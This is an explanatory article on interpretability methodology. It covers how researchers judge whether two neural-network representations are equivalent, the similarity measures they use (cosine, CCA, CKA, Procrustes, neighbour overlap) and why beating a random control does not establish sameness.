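# Testing whether two learned representations are practically equivalent

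## What does it mean for two learned representations to be the same?

Many findings in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, are claims that two representations are the same. For example, a team might use one collection of texts to find a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent honesty, find a similar pattern using a second collection, and conclude that the network has a single representation of honesty. Other teams make similar claims across training runs, languages or models. "Same" can mean several things, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers rarely specify which meaning they intend.

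### Activations and activation space

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, one per neuron. A layer with D neurons produces a list of D numbers for each input, which we can treat as a point in a D-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. In current language models, D is in the thousands.

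*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023), a survey of the field, defines a model's representation at a layer as the table of activations for a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Because the definition includes the set of inputs, two networks' representations may match on news articles but differ on computer code.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has activations for every token. Most of the work described below uses the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer adds to. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers average the token vectors or use the last token's vector.

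### Concept directions, probes and SAE features

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The simplest way to compute one is to take the difference between the average activations on texts that express the concept and on texts that express its opposite, a method called the difference of means. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (collecting the reward without solving the problem). For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories per side. They wrote the stories two at a time, one for each side, from a shared setup so that little except the concept would differ between them. The team computed the directions in six models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

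Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts from the sum whether a concept is present. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. The weights have D entries, as a concept direction does, and many studies treat the two as interchangeable. Yao and colleagues argue that they are different mathematical objects. A difference of means describes how activations change when the concept changes, whereas probe weights describe how to predict the concept from activations. If someone rescales one axis of activation space by a factor of ten, a displacement along that axis grows tenfold, but the matching probe weight must shrink to a tenth to keep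 the prediction the same. The cosine between the two is therefore meaningful only after one has chosen how to measure lengths and angles.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to name the concept in advance. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), an encoder computes strengths z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt vector. Each unit of the SAE, called an SAE feature, has a strength that varies from token to token and a fixed decoder vector. In that paper's main experiment, on the language model GPT-2, the SAE has 16,384 features, of which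 64 may be active at once.

### Steering, ablation and activation patching

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. To find out what a representation does, researchers change it and measure how the network's output changes.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Scherbakov and colleagues asked a model for a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. The model wrote that anyone can break free with determination when it was steered towards "hardiness", and wrote about people stuck in their economic brackets when it was steered the opposite way, towards "helplessness".

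Ablation removes a direction from each activation. If u is the direction scaled to length one, each activation h becomes h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. Because u is scaled to length one, the length of the original vector doesn't affect ablation, though it does affect steering. A study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests used one difference-of-means vector for both steering and ablation, and reported a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues cite this study and think its two experiments rely on different notions of what the direction is.

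Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual model a prompt to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They replaced the activations at that word with activations for "mill", averaged over a Spanish-to-English and a Polish-to-Russian prompt. The model can then output *moulin*, the French for "mill", which would be unlikely if the inserted activations were tied to their source languages.

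### Four kinds of claim

Claims of sameness across datasets concern one network and two collections of inputs. Two different language models had written the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, so the team could compute each direction twice, once per writer. The median cosine between the two versions was about 0.87. Sampling noise does not account for the shortfall, because directions from two disjoint halves of the full story set agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. Yet a direction from one writer's stories sorted the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. (AUROC is the probability that a random story with the concept scores higher than a random story with its opposite.)

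Comparing representations across seeds tests whether repeating one training procedure gives the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

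In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from prompts containing solved examples of an emotion-labelling task and added it to prompts without examples. On German texts, the model Qwen3-8B scored 16.9 out of 100 without a vector, 41.9 with the vector from German examples and 44.1 with the vector from English examples. This is evidence that the two vectors have a shared effect, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the vectors themselves are the same.

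Representations from different models are also hard to compare because the models may have different numbers of neurons and their axes do not correspond. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far apart each model places every pair of sentences, then correlating these distances between models. Across pairs of models drawn from a set of 16, the correlation averaged about 0.53, but it fell to about 0.10 when only close neighbours were counted. The models are therefore much more similar in their broad layout of sentences than in which sentences they place next to each other.

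### Four senses of "same"

The examples above use different standards for sameness, and a small invented case shows how they differ. A network with two neurons in its hidden layer receives four sentences: pleased and short, pleased and long, annoyed and short, annoyed and long. The first neuron represents sentiment (2 for pleased, −2 for annoyed) and the second represents length (1 for short, −1 for long), so the activations are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The output layer reads the first neuron and ignores the second. Four variants of this case follow.

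The rotated network turns every point by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), and its output layer uses the second neuron, so all outputs stay the same. But the difference of means for sentiment is (4, 0) in the original network and (0, 4) in the rotated one, and the cosine between these two vectors is zero.

The stretched network multiplies the length neuron by five. This loses no information, because dividing by five undoes it, but it changes the distances between sentences. The nearest neighbour of the short pleased sentence is the long pleased one in the original network, but the short annoyed one after stretching.

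The reduced network sets the length neuron to zero. Its outputs and its sentiment direction, (4, 0), match the original's, but nobody could recover sentence length from the reduced network.

The rewired network keeps the original activations exactly, but its output layer reads the second neuron. It sorts sentences by length.

| Variant, compared with the original | Equal coordinates | Equal up to rotation | Same information | Same output |
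|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stretched | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reduced | no | no | no | yes |
| Rewired | yes | yes | yes | no |

Equal coordinates are a sensible standard for two directions in the same layer of the same network. The standard is usually too strict for comparing different networks, because coordinates are partly arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose note that shuffling the features of an SAE rearranges its weights without changing the function it computes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) starts from a similar assumption, that rotating the features has no net effect if the weights applied to them are counter-rotated.

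Equality up to a change of basis allows for this, provided one specifies which changes are permitted. Klabunde and colleagues list six families, from reordering the neurons to arbitrary invertible linear maps with a shift. Their survey also describes a dispute over how permissive the standard should be. Raghu and colleagues wanted to allow every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that when there are more neurons than inputs, this standard counts all full-rank representations as equivalent. However, a permissive standard can also reveal shared structure that a strict one misses. Gerasimov and colleagues found SAE features that almost never reappeared under another seed, although the subspace they jointly span did. The different runs had apparently learned different axes for the same region of activation space.

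The third sense is based on information rather than geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats two representations as the same if neither adds any information about the input once the other is known. In practice the information has to be usable, so the paper defines sameness relative to a family of models that read the representations, such as all linear classifiers. Two representations that differ relative to one family may be the same relative to a more flexible family.

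A representation can contain information about a property without encoding it in one consistent direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) estimated a sentiment direction for Yoruba twice, once from each half of its topics. In one model the two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.101, though a probe at the same layer predicted sentiment with an accuracy of 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. Each half had about 30 pairs of messages, so these figures could also come from noisy estimates of a single direction.

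The fourth sense depends only on the model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports optimised steering vectors that were nearly orthogonal to difference-of-means vectors (absolute cosine at most 0.04) but had comparable effects on behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that, in deep linear networks, different representations can serve the same function and similar representations can serve different functions.

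This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's proof that representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that the input determines. The proof assumes an ideal reader for each task. An ideal reader could recover sentiment from the rewired network, even though the network's actual output layer does not.

Each of the first three senses implies the next, but sameness of output is not part of this ordering. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe such orderings in general, calling one criterion stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. They use this to explain a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a common representation, even when one model processes images and the other their captions. On their reading, the hypothesis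 is that representations agree on all distances, which is near the strong end of the ordering, but its main evidence is a count of shared nearest neighbours, which is near the weak end.

### Unrelated, related, practically equivalent

Whichever sense of sameness a researcher uses, the comparison produces a number for testing three hypotheses. Two representations are unrelated if their similarity equals the chance level, the average score of representations that have nothing to do with each other. They are related if their similarity exceeds that level. They are practically equivalent if the difference between them is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researcher chose beforehand to treat as negligible.

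The directions from the two story writers are clearly related, but whether they are practically equivalent depends on the measure and the margin. If the cosine similarity must be at least 0.95, their median of 0.87 is too low. If the measure is classification performance and a loss of 0.01 in AUROC is tolerable, they would probably pass, because with equal numbers of stories, swapping one writer's direction for the other's changed the median AUROC by at most 0.002. Passing that test would show that the directions perform similarly, even though they still differ.

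A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the statement the test tries to reject. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For similarity scores, researchers often estimate the p-value by shuffling, which means pairing the inputs of the two representations at random many times and counting how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how similar the representations are. A large p-value may only mean that there was too little data. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so it shows both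 the estimated size of the similarity and the uncertainty about it. In the study by Said and colleagues, the interval for every separately selected probe was entirely above 0.5, which rules out guessing but does not establish how far the probes are from perfect.

Most tests in this field take as their null hypothesis that two representations are unrelated, so rejecting it shows only evidence that they are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which uses shuffling to calibrate the zero point of similarity scores, states that its results are evidence for convergence, not proof, because similarity has no ground-truth scale. A test of practical equivalence needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin. Two one-sided tests (TOST) are the standard method for testing this null.

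## How is sameness measured, and what does each measure overlook?

An equivalence margin is defined on a particular measure, so researchers have to choose the measure before they can run a test. Every similarity measure is designed to be insensitive to some changes in a representation.

### Directions and subspaces

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

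where u·v is the sum of the products of their entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine stays the same if someone multiplies either vector by a positive number or rotates both vectors together. It therefore contains no information about the length of a steering vector. The two vectors must also share the same axes. Yao and colleagues note that researchers often carry a direction from one layer to another unchanged because both layers have the same number of neurons, which does not guarantee that the axes correspond.

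Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane. Two k-dimensional subspaces can be compared by their k principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already found. If the columns of the matrices U and V are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first and second subspace, respectively, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles.

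If all the principal angles are zero, the subspaces coincide, even if the networks use different axes inside them. A subspace can therefore reappear under a new seed when its individual SAE features do not. However, the average cosine of the angles can hide whether two subspaces share a direction. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have principal cosines of 1 and 0. Two planes tilted by 60 degrees in both directions share no line, but their cosines of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average.

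### Cosine similarity and agreement between scores

A common use of a direction is to score inputs. The score of an activation h along u is h·u. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the neurons over some set of inputs, the correlation between the scores along u and along v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

This formula reduces to the cosine when the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, either value can be larger.

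The cosine between two directions ignores the neurons' variances and correlations, so it can differ greatly from the correlation between the directions' scores. If two neurons have equal variance and their activations correlate at 0.9, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores correlate at 0.9 because each score is one neuron's activation. If the neurons are instead uncorrelated and the second has a standard deviation 100 times as large as the first, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98. Their scores correlate at only 0.05, because the second neuron dominates one score and is absent from the other.

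In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. For each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they fitted one direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space to the users' shared preferences. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.033, but their scores correlated at 0.610.

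The directions were correlated but not interchangeable. On new pairs of responses from Community Alignment, the direction fitted to that dataset picked the preferred response 70.5% of the time. The PRISM direction did so 59.8% of the time, less often than the reward model's original scoring direction (63.6%).

The agreement was much closer when the team divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was still only 0.372, but their scores correlated at 0.924. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices with an accuracy of 0.6697, compared with 0.6717 for the other half's own direction. Someone looking only at the cosine would have concluded that the two halves had different preferences.

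Score correlation is the more relevant measure for a claim about how a direction sorts inputs, but it holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If new texts activate one of the two correlated neurons without the other, the scores will differ. Even directions with highly correlated scores can have different effects when used for steering, because adding (1, 0) to an activation changes a different neuron from adding (0, 1).

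### Probe weights and steering vectors

The cosine between a probe's weights and a steering vector also depends on the scale of each axis. Suppose a concept shifts the average activations of two neurons by v = (1, 1), and the neurons vary independently around their averages with variances of 1 and 9. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe divides each neuron's shift by its variance, giving weights w = (1, 1/9). The cosine between v and w is only 0.78, even though both describe the same concept and neither contains sampling error.

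Changing the units of the second neuron changes this figure, even if the next layer's weights compensate so that the network's outputs stay the same:

| Second neuron's activations | Steering vector v | Probe weights w | Cosine | w·v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | (1, 1/3) | (1, 1/3) | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, 1/9) | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Multiplied by 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 1/27) | 0.35 | 1.11 |

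Adding the steering vector v raises the probe's score by w·v. This product does not depend on the units, so it is safer to report than the cosine when the units are arbitrary.

Yao and colleagues prove more generally that no rule for turning probe weights into a displacement stays consistent under every invertible linear change of axes, except the rule that sends everything to zero. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is meaningful if the only permitted changes are rotations, reflections and a uniform rescaling of all axes.

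Using the probe's weights as a steering vector also requires the overall scale of the activations to be fixed, because doubling every activation doubles a displacement but halves the probe weights that give the same score. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Bhalla and colleagues that nevertheless steered with both kinds of vector and compared them by cosine.

It also matters where one reads the activations. In an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and standard attention uses only the products of queries with keys. One can therefore transform all the queries by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the keys, which alters the cosine between two keys but not the model's output. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so it does not affect angles there.

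One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in it are facts about the model researchers actually have. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that these facts concern one training run, and that researchers need to show the angles are stable across seeds before generalising.

### Measures for whole representations

The following measures also work for two networks whose axes do not correspond, because they compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. Let X be the first network's table of activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Let Y be the corresponding table for the second network.

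Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can also compute it by multiplying every pair of rows within X, doing the same within Y, and taking the cosine between the two lists of products. CKA is unaffected by rotations and by uniform rescaling.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, the score stays the same under every invertible linear change of either representation. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the sums that account for more of X. Another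 variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions with little variance, and Yao and colleagues point out that this loses CCA's invariance.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) writes CCA and CKA in terms of each representation's principal components, the uncorrelated patterns of variation over the inputs. Both measures use the squared cosine between each component of one representation and each component of the other. CCA adds up these squared cosines and divides by the number of neurons in the smaller representation. CKA multiplies each squared cosine by the variances of both components before adding, so components with little variance hardly affect it.

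Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and reports the remaining squared error:

min over rotations R of ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖ ‖\* is the sum of the singular values. It ignores rotation but not scale. For this reason, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each table by its overall size, after which the distance lies between 0 and 2.

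Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the distances between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other, as Wu and Khosla did for sentences. Kang and colleagues note that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an added centring step. Many studies correlate the ranks of the distances instead, and this version ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

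Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. It does not measure how far away the neighbours are or how the inputs beyond them are arranged.

The invented network from the previous section, which has one neuron for sentiment and one for sentence length, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table compares each of its four variants with the original. RSA here uses the ranks of ordinary distances, and the last column uses one neighbour per sentence.

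| Variant | Cosine of sentiment directions | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (0 = same) | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reduced | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Rewired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reduced network has lost all information about sentence length, yet its CKA with the original is 0.97. Length accounted for only a fifth of the original variance, and CKA reduces its contribution further by squaring the variances. The stretched network has a perfect CCA score but zero neighbour overlap. The rewired network scores as equivalent to the original on every measure, because the measures use only activations and the two networks differ only in their output layers.

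### Stronger and weaker criteria

Part of this disagreement is systematic. Shi and colleagues define a criterion as a relation among the inputs, such as their neighbour sets or their distances, together with a tolerance and a fixed procedure for computing the score. They then ask which relations determine which others. If we know all the distances in a representation, we can put them in order. That order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from any given input, and the ranking determines that input's nearest neighbours, but none of these steps works in reverse.

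Two networks that agree exactly on distances also agree exactly on neighbours, but two networks can agree on every neighbour and still fail a test based on distances. Suppose one network places 101 texts along a straight line, with no two distances equal. Another places the same texts almost equally far from one another, with tiny differences that keep all the distances in the same order. Every text has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, for any k, so the neighbour overlap is 1. The linear CKA is only about 0.1, because the first network's variation lies along a single direction and the second's is spread almost evenly over 100 directions.

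Training can produce such differences. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place matching items close together and other items further apart. They prove that two common training objectives would, with enough data, produce distances in the same order but on different scales. A squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a constant of the model. This formula compresses the larger distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks receive. Two networks can therefore have a low CKA even if they have learned the same relation.

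Some researchers count how many links two networks' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This test is neither stronger nor weaker than comparing neighbour sets, because the tree and the neighbour sets do not determine each other, and a pair of networks can pass either test and fail the other. In practice the results may still overlap. In the image and text models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

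Strong agreement guarantees weak agreement only when the agreement is exact, but real tests allow a tolerance. Suppose two networks both separate 100 texts into the same two distant clusters of 50, but arrange the texts inside each cluster independently. CKA will be close to 1 because the gap between the clusters dominates the distances, yet only about one text in 49 will have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. A team that has shown equivalence within a margin on CKA still has to test nearest neighbours separately if its claim depends on them.

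The scale at which neighbour overlap compares two networks also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs cover a wider region than ten among 100,000, so the larger test compares the networks at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of a reported collapse in neighbour overlap on large test sets. That collapse is now part of the dispute over whether models converge.

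### Do the measures respond to the right changes?

Ding and colleagues treated similarity measures like diagnostic tests. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can do, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to other changes.

To test specificity, they assumed that two networks that differ only in their random seed are similar. They compared layers in five pairs of BERT models, which are early language models with 12 layers. PWCCA failed the test because its distance between the seventh layers of two such models was larger than its distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, since by its measure the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

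To test sensitivity, the team deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, until the layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different seeds. They also trained a sentiment probe on the remaining components. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
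|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA failed this test because its score did not change until most of the usable sentiment information was gone. The formula of Kang and colleagues shows that CKA weights components by their variance, so deleting the components with the least variance barely affected the score, even though the probe was using them.

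Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples. They checked whether representations that were further apart by each measure also differed more in probe accuracy, or in how well the model performed on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance, which researchers had often overlooked, performed consistently well. In one set of cases with unfamiliar data, no measure did statistically better than chance.

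Kang and colleagues found that CCA and CKA underestimate similarity when researchers can record only some of the neurons. In their experiments, even the CKA between a layer and a small sample of its own neurons was misleadingly low. This matters most for comparisons with brains, since researchers can usually read every neuron of an artificial network.

The assumption that a change of seed makes no difference is also questionable. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, can reach equally good solutions with a CKA below 1, because the starting weights determine the distances. More data does not remove the difference, but a penalty on large weights does. The proof covers an idealised form of training, and several of its predictions failed when they tested trained networks outside those conditions. Still, it shows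 that a measure that responds to a change of seed is not necessarily wrong, because the distances may really have changed.

### Alignments fitted and scored on the same pairs

Procrustes distance and CCA fit a transformation to the data before computing a score. When there are few items to compare, the fit can be good even if the representations have nothing in common.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* when they compared emotion vectors from stories with those from images in three models that process both. They computed a vector for each of six emotions by averaging a model's activations over many examples, subtracting the average of all six emotions and removing directions that also varied in neutral material. They did this separately for three collections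 of stories and four of images, which gave 36 comparisons between text and images across the three models.

Without any alignment, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had average cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. The team then found the rotation that best mapped the six text vectors onto the six image vectors, which raised the average cosine on those same six pairs to between 0.89 and 0.98. This increase is not strong evidence of a shared structure, because the average cosine still reached 0.86 when the team replaced the image vectors with random directions in one of the comparisons.

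A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, while six vectors contain fewer than 25,000 numbers. Such a rotation can map any six vectors onto any other six if the lengths and the angles within each set match. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the emotion vectors were close enough to perpendicular to one another for a good fit.

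To obtain a fairer score, Xing and colleagues fitted the rotation on five emotions and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each emotion had been the one left out. The comparison that they had used for the random control gave these average cosines:

| Image vectors | Fitted and scored on all six | Scored on the emotion left out |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.86 | 0.00 |

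Across all 36 comparisons, the held-out cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The team also shuffled the emotion labels 500 times, refitting the rotation each time, and counted a result as evidence of correspondence if it was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. All 27 comparisons with three of the image collections passed, but only four of nine passed with the fourth, a set of photographed faces called RAF-DB. In RAF-DB, the vector for disgust was closer to the one for happiness than in the other collections, so the relations among the other emotions poorly predicted its position.

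A held-out emotion's vector still partly depends on the others, because each vector is a difference from the average of all six. The shuffled sets keep this dependence, so they are a better comparison than random directions.

A stricter approach is to fit the alignment on data unrelated to the claim. To compare emotion vectors between two of the models, Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation to the models' activations on 3,000 general photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. The average cosine between matching vectors from one set of faces rose from near zero to 0.47. When they fitted the rotation on 3,000 neutral faces instead, the average reached 0.70. Neither rotation was fitted to the six emotions, so these gains cannot come from fitting and scoring the same pairs.

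## Why does beating a random control not show that two representations are the same?

Researchers often support a claim of sameness by comparing the measured similarity with that of a random control, which has no intended content, such as a random vector or inputs paired at random. If the measured similarity is clearly higher than the control's, the two representations are probably related. This does not show that they are the same, because related but different representations would also beat the control.

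### What the result can distinguish

Suppose a researcher compares two honesty directions. Before seeing the data, she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are unrelated, a 40% chance that they are related but different, and a 10% chance that they are practically equivalent. Unrelated pairs beat her random control 5% of the time, while related and equivalent pairs always beat it. Her two directions then beat the control.

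| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of beating the control | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Related but different | 40% | 100% | 76% |
| Practically equivalent | 10% | 100% | 19% |

The probability of practical equivalence has almost doubled, but only because the result made "unrelated" improbable. "Related but different" is still four times as probable as "practically equivalent", as it was before the test. The increase may be why such results feel like evidence that the representations are the same.

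The similarity score itself is more informative than its p-value, since cosines of 0.2 and 0.99 may both be far above chance.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because it lets weaker relations beat the random control. If the researcher scores 100 texts along both directions, a correlation of about 0.17 between the scores beats 95% of random pairings. With 10,000 texts, a correlation just under 0.02 is enough.

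Failing to beat a random control is more informative than beating one. Equivalent representations should beat it, so with enough data, failure is good evidence that two representations differ. Beating the control is therefore necessary for a claim of sameness but not sufficient.

### A pain direction and a joy direction

Two clearly different directions can be far more similar than chance would predict. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) studied whether language models can report a pain direction that a researcher adds to their activations. It reports a cosine of 0.24 between the pain and joy directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

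How unusual a cosine of 0.24 is depends on the spread of cosines between random directions. In a D-dimensional space, we can rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a second direction, written as a unit vector, is then the first entry of that vector. The squares of the vector's D entries add up to 1, so if it is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/D. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√D.

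Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 neurons per layer, according to the table of models in Jeong (2026), *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. The cosine between two uniformly random directions therefore has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.24 is about 15 standard deviations above chance. The probability that two random directions would be this similar is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

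Yet the two directions have little in common. If we split the pain direction into a part along the joy direction and a part perpendicular to it, the part along joy accounts for 0.24², or about 6%, of the squared length. The other 94% is perpendicular, and the angle between the directions is 76 degrees. The same calculation for Ferrara's other directions gives:

| Direction compared with pain | Cosine | Standard deviations above chance | Share of squared length |
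|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.44 | 28 | 19% |
| Joy | 0.24 | 15 | 6% |
| Anger | 0.16 | 10 | 3% |
| Calm | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Ocean, bread and music | at most 0.03 | at most 2 | at most 0.1% |

The number of standard deviations also depends on the width of the model. In Gemma-3 1B, which has 1,152 neurons per layer, a cosine of 0.24 would be only 8 standard deviations above chance, although the shared part would still be 6%. The number can therefore be larger just because the model is wider.

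The cosines also depend on how Ferrara computed the vectors. The pain direction is the average activation on descriptions of pain minus the average on matched descriptions of fear, sadness, other negative emotion and painless bodily sensations. The joy direction is the average on thirty first-person descriptions of joyful situations minus the average on neutral sentences. In both cases, Ferrara then removed the largest principal components of the comparison texts' activations, which together explained up to half of the variance.

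The two vectors therefore have different baselines. Much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states probably cancels out of the pain direction, which may be why it does not point away from joy. The cosine could have been quite different if the vectors had been raw differences from neutral text.

### Activations that vary along few directions

The figure of 1/64 applies if unrelated directions are equally likely to point anywhere in activation space. Directions computed from real activations usually are not, because the activations vary much more along some directions than others. If a few directions account for much of the variation between texts, the difference between almost any two sets of texts will lie partly along them, so two unrelated concept directions can have a sizeable cosine, positive or negative.

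We can estimate the effect with the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

PR equals D if all the variances are equal and 1 if all the variation lies along one direction. If two vectors are drawn independently from a zero-mean distribution with these variances, their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√PR, not 1/√D.

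For example, suppose ten directions in a layer with 4,096 neurons each account for 5% of the variance, and the rest is spread evenly over the remaining directions. PR is then about 40, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.16, ten times the value for uniformly random vectors. A cosine of 0.24 would be only 1.5 standard deviations above chance.

This probably does not explain the similarity between pain and joy, because Ferrara removed the largest components from both vectors. The directions for ocean, bread and music went through similar processing, and their cosines with pain were at most 0.03. Three topics are a small sample, but they suggest that unrelated directions processed in this way are nearly perpendicular to pain. Comparing joy with these directions gives better evidence that pain and joy are related than the comparison with 1/64 does.

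A second problem arises when all activations share a large common component. If the average cosine between the activations for two texts is 0.9, the cosine for two unrelated texts will typically be about 58 standard deviations above the chance level for uniformly random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Subtracting the average activation or taking a difference of means removes the common component, but neither makes the variance equal in all directions.

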